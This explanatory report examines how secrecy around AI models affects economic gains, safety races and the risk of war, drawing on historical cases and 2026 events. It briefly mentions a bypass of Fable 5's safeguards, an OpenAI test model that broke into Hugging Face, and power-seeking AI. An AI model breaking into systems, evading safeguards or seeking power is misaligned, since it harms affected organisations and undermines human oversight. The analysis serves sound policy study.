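Secrecy gives the developer of a better AI model a larger share of the gains but usually makes the total smaller. In 2026, competition limited developers' share for most ordinary uses, because customers who couldn't get an American model, or thought it too expensive, could use a Chinese one that was a few months behind. That delay mattered more in cybersecurity, where Anthropic and the US government decided who could defend themselves with the best model, and American institutions mostly got access first.

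### How a secret makes money

Any number of companies can use the same algorithm at once, whereas only one can use the full power of a given chip. Economists call the algorithm a non-rival good. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), points out that free access to such goods lets more people use them at little extra cost. A developer that keeps its method secret stops rivals from selling the same service, so it can charge more than the service costs to provide.

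Suppose 100 million people might subscribe to an AI service. The most each would pay per month is spread evenly between $0 and $100, and serving each subscriber costs $20 a month. If several companies know how to provide the service, competition pushes the price towards $20. At that price, 80 million people subscribe. They value the service at $60 a month on average, which is $40 more than they pay, so together they gain $3.2 billion a month.

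If only one company knows the method and it charges P dollars, its monthly profit in millions of dollars is

(P − 20) × (100 − P)

The company's profit is highest at a price of $60, when 40 million people subscribe. It makes a profit of $1.6 billion a month, and its subscribers gain $0.8 billion. Another $0.8 billion in potential benefit is lost because another 40 million people would pay more than the service costs to provide, but not $60. A company can reduce this loss by selling them a cheaper version, as most AI companies do.

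Secrecy also slows later invention, because outsiders can't improve a method they don't know. But without any secrecy, the company might not have done the research. If the research cost $10 billion, the company in the example would earn that back after just over six months of monopoly, but it never would if rivals could copy the method at once. If the project had only a 50% chance of success, the company would need more than a year of monopoly to justify the risk.

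Bostrom traces this trade-off to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, but lists several reasons companies would still invest if they had to share their ideas. Copying takes time, so the inventor keeps a head start. Companies that do their own research are better at understanding other people's. Some can give software away and sell something that goes with it, such as technical support. Many of the best researchers also prefer employers who let them publish. Open research also duplicates less work. Bostrom concludes that a general rule in favour of openness could either speed up or slow down progress. If it slowed progress only a little, wider use of existing technology could make up for the loss.

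A developer can keep its method secret and still sell access to its model to anyone. OpenAI hides how it trained its models, but businesses in most countries can pay to use them. When a developer or a government restricts access to a model, some customers can't use it at any price, and their competitors may have it.

| Group | When the developer hides its method | When the developer or its government restricts access |
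|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Earn more until rivals find or copy the method | Lose sales to the excluded customers |
| Rival companies | Have to repeat the research | Can sell to the excluded customers |
| Users | Pay more, but can still buy the service | Gain an advantage if they have access and fall behind if they don't |
| Other countries | Pay a foreign company for the service | May lose the service and have to pay for a replacement |

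Bostrom argues that openness makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, but that it also narrows the gap between competitors. The leader might then lose its lead if it paused for six months to work on safety.

### American patents in the Second World War

The best measurement of how secrecy affects later invention comes from wartime America. From July 1940, the US patent office could order applicants to keep an invention secret and refuse them a patent for as long as the order lasted. Applicants who disclosed the invention could lose their patent rights and, from 1941, go to prison for up to two years. Gross (2022) estimates in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* that the office issued about 11,200 such orders, roughly one for every 25 patent applications. They covered radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and much else. The office lifted nearly all of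 them on 30 November 1945.

Because so many orders ended on the same day, an invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross measured follow-on invention by citations in later patents. He compared secret patents from each year with public ones from the same year and field, then looked at how the difference changed over the war. This largely avoids the problem that officials picked out unusually important inventions to keep secret.

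Among companies and inventors without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. Gross found no such pattern for inventions that officials considered for secrecy but left public, which suggests that secrecy caused the difference. The effect was strongest among citing patents filed three or four years after the secret one, then faded. In a shorter article on the study, Gross writes that the policy may have eliminated a full generation of follow-on invention.

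Contractors' patents showed no detectable effect, perhaps because contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers.

The orders also changed what companies worked on. Companies that received many orders in a field were more likely to stop patenting there, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without a government customer. Gross also searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from patents. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, compared with about 10% of those from ordinary patents. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

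The policy seems to have worked as a security measure. New technical words from secret patents appeared in books no more often than other new words until 1945, when their use jumped.

Patents didn't list citations until 1947, so the study misses earlier follow-on inventions, and some companies may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Wartime orders were also harsher than ordinary trade secrecy, because they often stopped the inventor from selling the product. A closer parallel in AI is a government order that keeps a model off the market. But ordinary trade secrecy also denies outside inventors access to the idea, and large companies can better afford to rediscover it. Gross adds that established companies might gain from secrecy if it holds back new competitors.

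### Britain and the atomic secret

Secrecy can also deny a country knowledge that it helped create. British and Canadian scientists worked with the Americans on the atomic bomb, and British leaders expected the cooperation to continue after the war. But in August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing nuclear information even with close allies. A British participant recalls in WGBH's *McMahon Act and the Sharing of Nuclear Information* that the law came as "a considerable shock". Cooperation continued in areas that interested the Americans, particularly the control of raw materials.

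On 8 January 1947, a small group of British ministers decided to build an atomic bomb without American help. *What's the Context?* (2022), an article by British government historians, says the ministers knew the country couldn't afford it. They wanted protection and independence, and hoped nuclear research would help industry recover. The programme took about 11% of the Ministry of Supply's budget between 1946 and 1952, according to the UK Defence Journal. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, but the United States did not agree to full nuclear cooperation until 1958.

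Britain therefore spent six years and a good deal of scarce money repeating work its own scientists had contributed to. The Truman administration had hoped that its nuclear monopoly would give it leverage over the Soviet Union, but Soviet spies had already sent many of the secrets to Moscow. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, three years before Britain. Espionage doesn't explain the whole difference, because the Soviet Union also put far more resources into its programme. Still, a legal ban most reliably affects the countries that obey it, and these are mostly allies.

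### Public-key cryptography

In the 1970s, Britain's intelligence agency GCHQ had a valuable secret but gained little from it commercially. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and distributing keys was a constant problem for the armed forces. In 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ proved that people could in principle communicate securely without sharing a key first if the recipient took part in the encryption. Clifford Cocks's 1973 method, later called RSA, made this practical. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the result. Anyone can use that number to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the two primes can read it. A few months later, Malcolm Williamson found a related method.

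Ellis explains in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that most scientists want to publish first, but GCHQ kept its work secret because cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know as little about it as possible.

After academics in the United States rediscovered the ideas in 1976 and 1977, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology patented RSA, and its inventors founded a company to sell it. The published work became the basis of most common internet security protocols, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. By the time GCHQ revealed its part in 1997, others had built an industry on the ideas. In his speech *Front doors and strong locks*, Hannigan (2016), then GCHQ's director, credited this success to academics and the young internet industry and admitted that the agency had not been keen to share.

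GCHQ also missed some of the uses of its own invention. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, the security expert Schneier argues that people who protect military messages didn't think of the problems of businesses and private citizens, and so never came up with digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Ellis's account is consistent with this, since it doesn't mention signatures. Schneier also says the British didn't see their method as an answer to the problem of distributing keys, which is hard to accept because Ellis's account begins with that problem.

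The rest of the world probably lost only a few years, because outsiders found the ideas soon afterwards and computers in the early 1970s were too expensive for wide use. Britain lost more, because secrecy protected its military advantage for a while, but the patent, the company and most of the credit went to the Americans.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws within two months. On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power and water suppliers, hospitals and makers of widely used software. The countries included India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany,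 Japan and South Korea, according to The Free Press Journal.

Anthropic said nobody had yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. It also expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, so early users had limited time to fix their systems before attackers got the same kind of tools.

Banks complained most about the order in which customers got access. Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) describes a scramble among the world's banks after large American ones received the model first. On the same day, Joachim Nagel, president of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, said that all relevant institutions should have such technology "to avoid competitive distortions" (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). The Bundesbank wanted the European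 Union to demand access. According to The Next Web, it argued that European banks couldn't realistically test their defences without the model.

As late as July, only a very small number of banks in Britain had access, and most of them were the British operations of American lenders, according to a news report carried by Euronext. A bank's size may have mattered as well as its nationality. GARP, a professional association for risk managers, quotes a vice chair of the US Federal Reserve as saying that "banks of all sizes" were worried about access.

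Some of the benefits reached organisations that never used Mythos. If a software maker finds and repairs a flaw in a program that a million companies run, every company that installs the update is safer. Anthropic chose many of its partners for this reason. But if an American bank repairs a flaw in its own payment system, that doesn't help a German bank that uses a different system. Nagel's complaint is therefore strongest for software that companies write for themselves.

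### The order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026 the US government went further and ordered Anthropic, in a letter from the Commerce Department, to cut off foreigners from two models the company had just released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order applied to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

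The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration, which turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with such a weakness, no company could release new ones. But the company had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not publish the order or its evidence.

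The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied partly on rules about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet required a licence for every foreigner. The department had also told companies for years that using software over the internet didn't count as an export. If it keeps its new position, it could control foreign access to many other American AI services. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the order's breadth unprecedented. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

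The government restored access in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5, and Anthropic said it could supply the model to a group of American organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure. On 30 June officials lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) notes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the department kept the option of restoring the controls. At the government's request, OpenAI also initially limited its new GPT-5.6 model to approved partners.

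For the first two weeks, the order gave American businesses no advantage over foreign ones, because nobody had the models. Anthropic lost sales, and its competitors could win its customers. The restrictions favoured American organisations only from 26 June. That advantage outlasted the formal controls on Mythos 5, since large British banks were still waiting for the model in July, when Anthropic said it had begun supplying organisations abroad.

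### How allies and markets reacted

European politicians treated the order as proof that Europe depended too much on the United States. Nolan (2026) writes in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Washington had in effect used a "kill switch" for the first time. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists politicians from rival parties in France and the Netherlands who called for AI sovereignty, meaning AI that their own countries control. Semafor reports that a prominent French far-right leader said countries without their own frontier models would always depend on other powers. The European Commission was more restrained, with its spokesperson saying that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder.

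Christakis, a professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues that the United States didn't intend the order as a kill switch against any ally. Fortune (2026) suggests that it may have had more to do with Anthropic, which President Trump had attacked as a left-wing company, than with foreign users. Either explanation fits the facts better than a plan to weaken European business, since Anthropic's American customers lost access too. But a hospital in Lyon that loses access to a model has the same problem whatever the reason. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) warns that such cut-offs are becoming normal.

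Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the founder of the South Korean company Upstage called for his country to become as self-reliant as possible, and that Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences. Japan would then be replacing one American supplier with another. Gordon also quotes Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, who expected governments and companies to consider models from Mistral, Cohere and Chinese developers.

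Investors appeared to see an opportunity for China. Shares in Zhipu AI rose by more than 30% on the Monday after the order, though Zhipu also released a new version of its open-weight model, GLM-5.2, around the same time, which may have contributed. The company took advantage of the timing to say that frontier intelligence "should not belong to only a few people".

If many countries respond by building their own models, they will repeat each other's work, much as Britain repeated American work on the atomic bomb. The duplication could still be worth paying for as insurance. It would also create more competitors, but probably not at the frontier.

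### Chinese open-weight models

Open-weight models weaken both kinds of secrecy. Nobody can take back a downloaded copy, and any cloud provider with enough chips can offer the model, so no single seller controls the price.

In June 2026, by Gordon's figures, a million tokens of output cost $3.48 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $50 with Fable 5, which made the American model about 14 times as expensive. It can still be worth the price if it completes more tasks. Suppose a task takes 100,000 tokens of output, which cost $0.35 with DeepSeek and $5.00 with Fable, leaving aside the charge for input. If Fable completes ten more tasks out of every 100, the customer pays an extra $465 per 100 tasks, or $46.50 for each additional success. A law firm might gladly pay that to avoid redoing an hour's work, but an online shop that needs product descriptions would not.

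DeepSeek's low price therefore limits what Anthropic can charge. A customer will pay for the better model only up to the price of the cheaper one plus what the extra quality is worth to them. As Chinese models improve, the difference in quality shrinks for one task after another, and Anthropic has to cut its price or offer something new.

Prices per token can be misleading because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol was better and cheaper per task than Zhipu's GLM-5.4, so customers gained from competition among American companies as well.

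Many customers have chosen Chinese models. In the week before Gordon's article, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many companies' models, came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi. OpenRouter's figures probably overstate China's share, because the platform attracts developers who compare prices, and many users of American models buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. But the figures also leave out companies that run Chinese models on their own machines.

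This popularity has so far brought Chinese companies little money compared with OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the gain from cheap Chinese models has therefore gone to the people and businesses that use them, many of them outside China.

Chinese developers have good reasons to publish their weights. A company that is months behind couldn't charge a monopoly price anyway, so it gives up less by publishing. Some developers can also earn money from related products, as in Bostrom's example of giving away software and selling support for it. Alibaba, for instance, sells cloud computing, and a popular free model can bring it customers.

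Cheap models also help the Chinese government spread AI through industry, which is the main aim of its published targets. Beijing can use them in diplomacy too, by presenting them to lower-income countries as a tool for development and contrasting them with expensive, restricted American models, as Semafor reports. The June order made that argument easier to make. Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research whom Gordon quotes, called the order "a great move for China".

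### If China limits access too

China's openness might not last. In early July, officials from the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and other technology companies to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Citing Reuters, Nusca (2026) reports in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* that the talks covered both open-weight and closed models, as well as restrictions on who may fund Chinese AI start-ups.

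Such limits could raise costs for the many American businesses that have come to depend on cheap Chinese AI, Semafor notes. American worries about dependence on China are similar to European worries about dependence on the United States. A company that uses Qwen through a Chinese website could lose access overnight, but the risk is smaller for a company that runs the model itself. Beijing could withhold the next version of Qwen, but it couldn't delete the copies that foreigners already have. Those copies would keep working, though they would slowly fall behind newer models.

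China would lose out too, because it would find it harder to present itself as the generous AI power, and competitors would try to take its place. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has promised "aggressive" prices for Meta's first premium AI service.

The export controls China proposed in October were narrower than the ideas discussed in July, but by December DeepSeek and MiniMax were delaying the release of their newest weights, and MiniMax was restricting some of M4's abilities. This fits the idea that openness is mainly a strategy for companies that are behind. Once a Chinese company has an ability that nobody else has, it and its government have the same reasons for secrecy as an American company and its government.

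### When do the gains reach users?

How much an inventor gains from keeping an invention secret depends mainly on how long rivals take to match it. Suppose the service in the subscription example stays useful for three years. The company has a monopoly at first, and the price falls to cost as soon as rivals catch up.

| Months until rivals catch up | Company's profit before research costs | Users' gain | Company's share |
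|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $115.2 billion | 0% |
| 8 | $12.8 billion | $96.0 billion | 12% |
| 30 | $48.0 billion | $43.2 billion | 53% |
| 36 | $57.6 billion | $28.8 billion | 67% |

The United States led China by about eight months in the spring of 2026. With a lead that long, the company would recover $10 billion of research costs and users would still get most of the gain. This outcome is fairly good for everyone and resembles the market for ordinary AI services in 2026. With a 30-month lead, the total gain would be smaller and the company would get more than half of it.

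The calculation assumes that rivals have enough chips to serve everyone. If chips are scarce, prices stay above cost even when every developer knows the same methods, and the owners of chips and data centres collect the difference. Bostrom expects computing power to matter more if algorithms are open, which would tie influence over AI more closely to existing wealth and political power. Even if every company published its secrets now, much of the income from AI would still go to American owners of hardware.

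Governments can also keep competitors out. If Washington bans Chinese models and Beijing bans exports of them, a customer in Brazil or Kenya has fewer sellers to choose from, even though the technology exists in both the United States and China.

AGI could make competition less effective in another way, because its developer might earn more by using it than by selling access to it. AI companies now mainly sell access, and their customers keep part of what they earn with it. A company with the only AGI could design drugs, write software or trade shares itself, competing with its former customers. Bostrom notes that even a short period of exclusive knowledge can be profitable in this way. If the company used a seven-month lead to discover and patent a hundred new drugs, a rival that then built AGI would be too late to patent them, and the patents could keep prices high for most of 20 years.

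## How do secrecy and fear of a rival affect safety and the risk of war?

Fear of a rival gives AI developers a reason to cut safety work, and secrecy often makes that fear worse. In some formal models, though, developers take more risks when they know exactly how close their rivals are. Secrecy is more clearly harmful when developers want to slow down together, because each needs to see that the others have slowed down too. A war between the United States and China over AI looks unlikely, but it would become more likely if either believed the other was secretly about to gain a lasting advantage.

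### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill at building AI, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

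Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a successful AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e (enmity) measures how much the team dislikes a rival's win. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a margin D. The trailing team can win only if its safety level is more than D below the leader's, so its AI would succeed with a probability of just under s − D. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect (1 − e)s. It therefore gains nothing by cutting safety as long as

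s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing the race, so it chooses

s = min(1, D/e)

With a margin of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The trailing team could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, but its expected payoff would then be slightly less than the 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 it expects from letting the leader win. If enmity rose to 1, the leader would have to cut its safety to 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80%.

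Nobody has measured D or e for real companies or countries, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The model also assumes that each team chooses its safety level once and that every precaution slows a team down. Usefully, it shows that a leader can be careful without too much risk of losing if it is far ahead or if its rival wouldn't much mind losing.

### Is it safer not to know?

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when teams know less. They assume that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. A large µ means that skill matters more than risk-taking in deciding who wins. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

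| Importance of skill (µ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When everyone knows both teams' capabilities, close races are dangerous because the leader has to cut safety to stay ahead. If each team knows only its own capability, the danger comes instead from weak teams that gamble. A weak team wins only if its rival is also weak, which rarely happens when skill varies a lot. Secrecy about capabilities is therefore safer in the top row of the table but more dangerous in the bottom row, where skill and enmity both matter less.

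Complete ignorance is the safest case, but companies constantly test their models, so in practice the choice is between the last two columns.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that openness is safer in a wider range of cases once luck plays a part. In their model, a team's performance is still its capability minus its safety, but the team that performs better doesn't always win. If it is ahead by d, its chance of winning is

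1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

The number m measures how strongly a lead determines who wins. With a lead of 0.2, the leading team wins 73% of the time if m is 5 and 98% of the time if m is 20. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, m is infinite, so any lead guarantees victory.

Public knowledge of how far apart teams are can make a race safer or more dangerous, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less, while teams that discover they are close cut safety to get ahead. If luck matters a lot, cutting safety adds little to a team's chance of winning, so even close rivals stay fairly careful. In one set of simulations, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when m was below about 6 and more dangerous when m was higher.

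Openness has sometimes made a race worse. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the Americans that they were behind, and President Eisenhower then gave new priority to a satellite project that he had allowed to fall behind schedule. South Africa, by contrast, had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own. These cases fit the model but are a weak test of it, partly because South Africa had no neighbour that could easily have joined a nuclear race.

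Whether publishing capabilities would make an AGI race safer depends partly on what developers still need to discover. If they need only more compute and better versions of known methods, a small lead could decide the race, and knowing that a rival is close could be dangerous. Openness looks safer if they need a new idea that anyone might find. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as a technology nears completion, which would make openness about capabilities riskiest just before AGI.

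They also find that a race is more dangerous if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. This assumption fits AI better than the original one, that only the winner's safety matters. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was still in testing, and a company in second place could have had the same accident.

### The case against secret training

In these models, each team knows how safe its AI is, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, is more worried about a team that wrongly believes its AI is safe. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he predicts that the developer of the first AGI will keep it a closely guarded secret for months while using it to build stronger systems. Only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the AI could be trusted. A similarly small group of company leaders and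 selected executive-branch officials would decide which warnings to take seriously.

Suppose an AI has a dangerous flaw, and each person who examines it has a 1% chance of noticing. Thirty people working independently would find the flaw with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

For 300 people, the figure is 95%. Real reviewers share methods and blind spots, so adding more would help less, but the outsiders whom secrecy excludes are the people least likely to share the project's assumptions.

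Kokotajlo expects the White House to know about the project but to admit few outside experts to it, because each could leak information. An employee who raised the alarm publicly might then look like a traitor. Kokotajlo also fears that the few people in control could use the AI to seize power.

As a compromise, he proposes keeping the weights secret but telling the public what the best internal models can do. Companies would publish their reasons for believing those models are safe, let employees criticise these reasons openly, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access.

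The obvious drawback of announcing progress towards AGI is that rivals would learn how far ahead the leader is. Kokotajlo used to think this would make them race harder. He now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway, and to find out through spying. Stalin learned of the Manhattan Project through spies, even though it was kept secret from most of Congress.

His new view is too confident about China, because Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia chips are inconsistent with an all-out race, though news of an American AGI might well change that policy. The better argument for disclosure is that secrecy won't necessarily keep a rival calm, because people who lack information often imagine something worse than the truth.

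In the late 1950s, for example, secrecy allowed the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to bluff about his country's missiles, and the bluff helped to produce a much larger American arsenal. Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. Americans feared a "missile gap". By 1961, when they learned the truth, the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had 40. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States had built more than 1,000 by 1965.

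A Chinese planner in 2026 would have a similar problem estimating the American lead. The best public American models were about eight months ahead of Chinese ones in the spring, and Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that developers usually wait three to nine months before announcing a new capability. If Chinese companies released their own models at once, the true American lead could be anywhere from 11 to 17 months, and a cautious planner would prepare for 17.

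### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe and respond in kind. Secrecy about AI can easily cause one. An American company might hide a model only to stop spies from stealing it, but to the Chinese government, this could look the same as hiding a weapon. China might then expand its own secret work, which would seem to confirm American fears.

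Rendall and colleagues argue that such a race would bring three dangers: a rival could win, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of AI. People in the leading country can easily forget the first danger. The United States can't be certain of staying ahead if it provokes China into racing.

AI could contribute to a war by making weapons faster, which would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A nuclear state that is falling behind might also let a computer decide whether to launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. Military power is also harder to judge when much of it is software, because inspectors can count missiles but not the flaws that an AI has found in an enemy's computer networks. Each side might therefore expect to win a war, and one of them might not know that the other had already broken into its command system. States that feared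 a surprise attack on their nuclear weapons could also be quicker to use them, even if no such attack was possible.

The danger of losing control comes from AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers saw at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. A race leaves less time to prevent this and makes it harder for the leading countries to cooperate on safety.

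Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the problem of time with a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, AI development is safe only while the most capable system is below the level its developers know how to handle. Suppose researchers need nine months to make each new level of capability safe. They keep up if developers take a year to reach each level, but if a race shortens that to six months, they fall three months further behind with every level and are a year behind after four.

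Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion, that the United States should race to build a lead and later use part of it to work on safety. The formula s = min(1, D/e) partly supports him, since a larger lead D allows the leader to be more careful. But racing could also increase enmity, e. If it raised D from 0.2 to 0.3 and e from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level, s, would fall from 0.4 to 0.3. Rendall and colleagues add that a government must choose to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

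Fear of a rival can also weaken regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticises the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the race, a belief he finds in statements by American officials, OpenAI and Google. He argues that a lead that disappears within months isn't worth a permanent loss of oversight. His evidence that leads disappear so quickly is weak. He relies on the gap between American and Chinese models' scores falling from 9% to 2% in 13 months, but a gap in scores is a poor measure of how many months one country is ahead. By December 2026, the gap on harder tests was growing. However, his argument doesn't depend on the gap closing completely. Even if the lead stayed at seven or eight months, the rival would gain any dangerous ability the leader develops within a year, and the country that gave up its rules would have to face it without them.

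### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists hope that the threat of sabotage could stop a race before it goes too far. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose a system they call mutual assured AI malfunction. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed. If one state tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every state would expect this, none would try.

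A rival would begin with spying. It could then secretly corrupt a training run, more openly attack a data centre's computers or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe the major powers already have some ability to do these things. They want governments to make the threat more stable by explaining in advance how they would respond, building data centres away from cities and letting others check that a project is harmless.

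A threat to attack a rival's AI project can work only if the state making it notices a dangerous project in time and is able to stop it. The rival has to believe the state would act, and both have to know which projects would lead to an attack.

Dangerous AI projects are hard to detect because they look like harmless ones. Suppose that one of a rival's 20 large AI projects is a bid for dominance, and that a spy agency correctly identifies a dangerous project 90% of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 10% of the time. On average, the agency would raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so if its government attacked every flagged project, about two in three targets would be harmless. METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic, with the company's help, to estimate how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. A foreign agency would have to reach a similar judgement more quickly and without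 that help.

Sabotage might also fail, because the United States and China have many data centres and copies of a finished model's weights could be anywhere. Destroying the chips would limit how many copies of the model could run, but wouldn't destroy the model. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear whether cyberattacks alone would be enough. Among the critics they cite, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that mutual sabotage probably won't work, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute identifies changes the plan would need before it could deter anyone.

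The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. A state whose training run fails can't easily tell a foreign attack from a software fault. It might retaliate for an accident, or respond to a real cyberattack by bombing a data centre. Companies might also hide their projects underground or divide them among many sites, which would make detection even harder.

Defenders of the plan reply that the largest training runs need too many chips and too much power to stay completely hidden. They add that a threat can deter without being certain to succeed. A company that expects to lose six months of work in one attempt out of three may decide that a secret project isn't worth the money. Governments are likely to consider sabotage whether or not anyone proposes it, so they would do better to discuss the limits beforehand.

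That last reply is the most persuasive. It supports holding talks about which projects each side would find intolerable, but it doesn't show that the threats would keep the peace. Nuclear deterrence rests on an attack everyone would notice, whereas deterrence by sabotage would depend on both governments correctly judging software progress, and experts who study it often disagree.

### Would a state attack first?

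A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, but neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both do. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the risks of preventive attack, and find it hard to imagine either country starting a war over activity that looks harmless. Many leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would reduce the danger of war but make them less careful about the technology.

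How tempted leaders are to attack a rival's project depends on how dangerous they believe it is. Suppose they see a 10% chance that the project would let the rival dominate them, and a 50% chance that an attack would stop it. Attacking would reduce the risk of domination by five percentage points. If they thought nuclear war was as bad as domination, they would attack only if the chance of causing a nuclear war was below 5%. If spies reported that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, the leaders might raise their estimate of the risk from 10% to 80%. The same attack would then reduce the risk by 40 points, so it would seem worthwhile even with a 39% chance of nuclear war.

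Secrecy makes an AGI project more frightening to a rival, but it also makes the project harder to hit, so an attack is less likely to succeed. The danger may be greatest when a rival knows that a project exists and where it is, but not what it is for, as with a large, guarded data centre.

Rendall and colleagues note that states have accepted a risk of nuclear war before, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They also warn that an AI race could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Leaders who would never bomb a data centre in a rival's own territory might still fight over Taiwan, because it makes many of the chips that data centres use.

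### What Trump and Xi agreed

The American and Chinese presidents began to discuss AI at their meeting in Beijing in May 2026. During Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, they agreed that the two countries would hold a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and create a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

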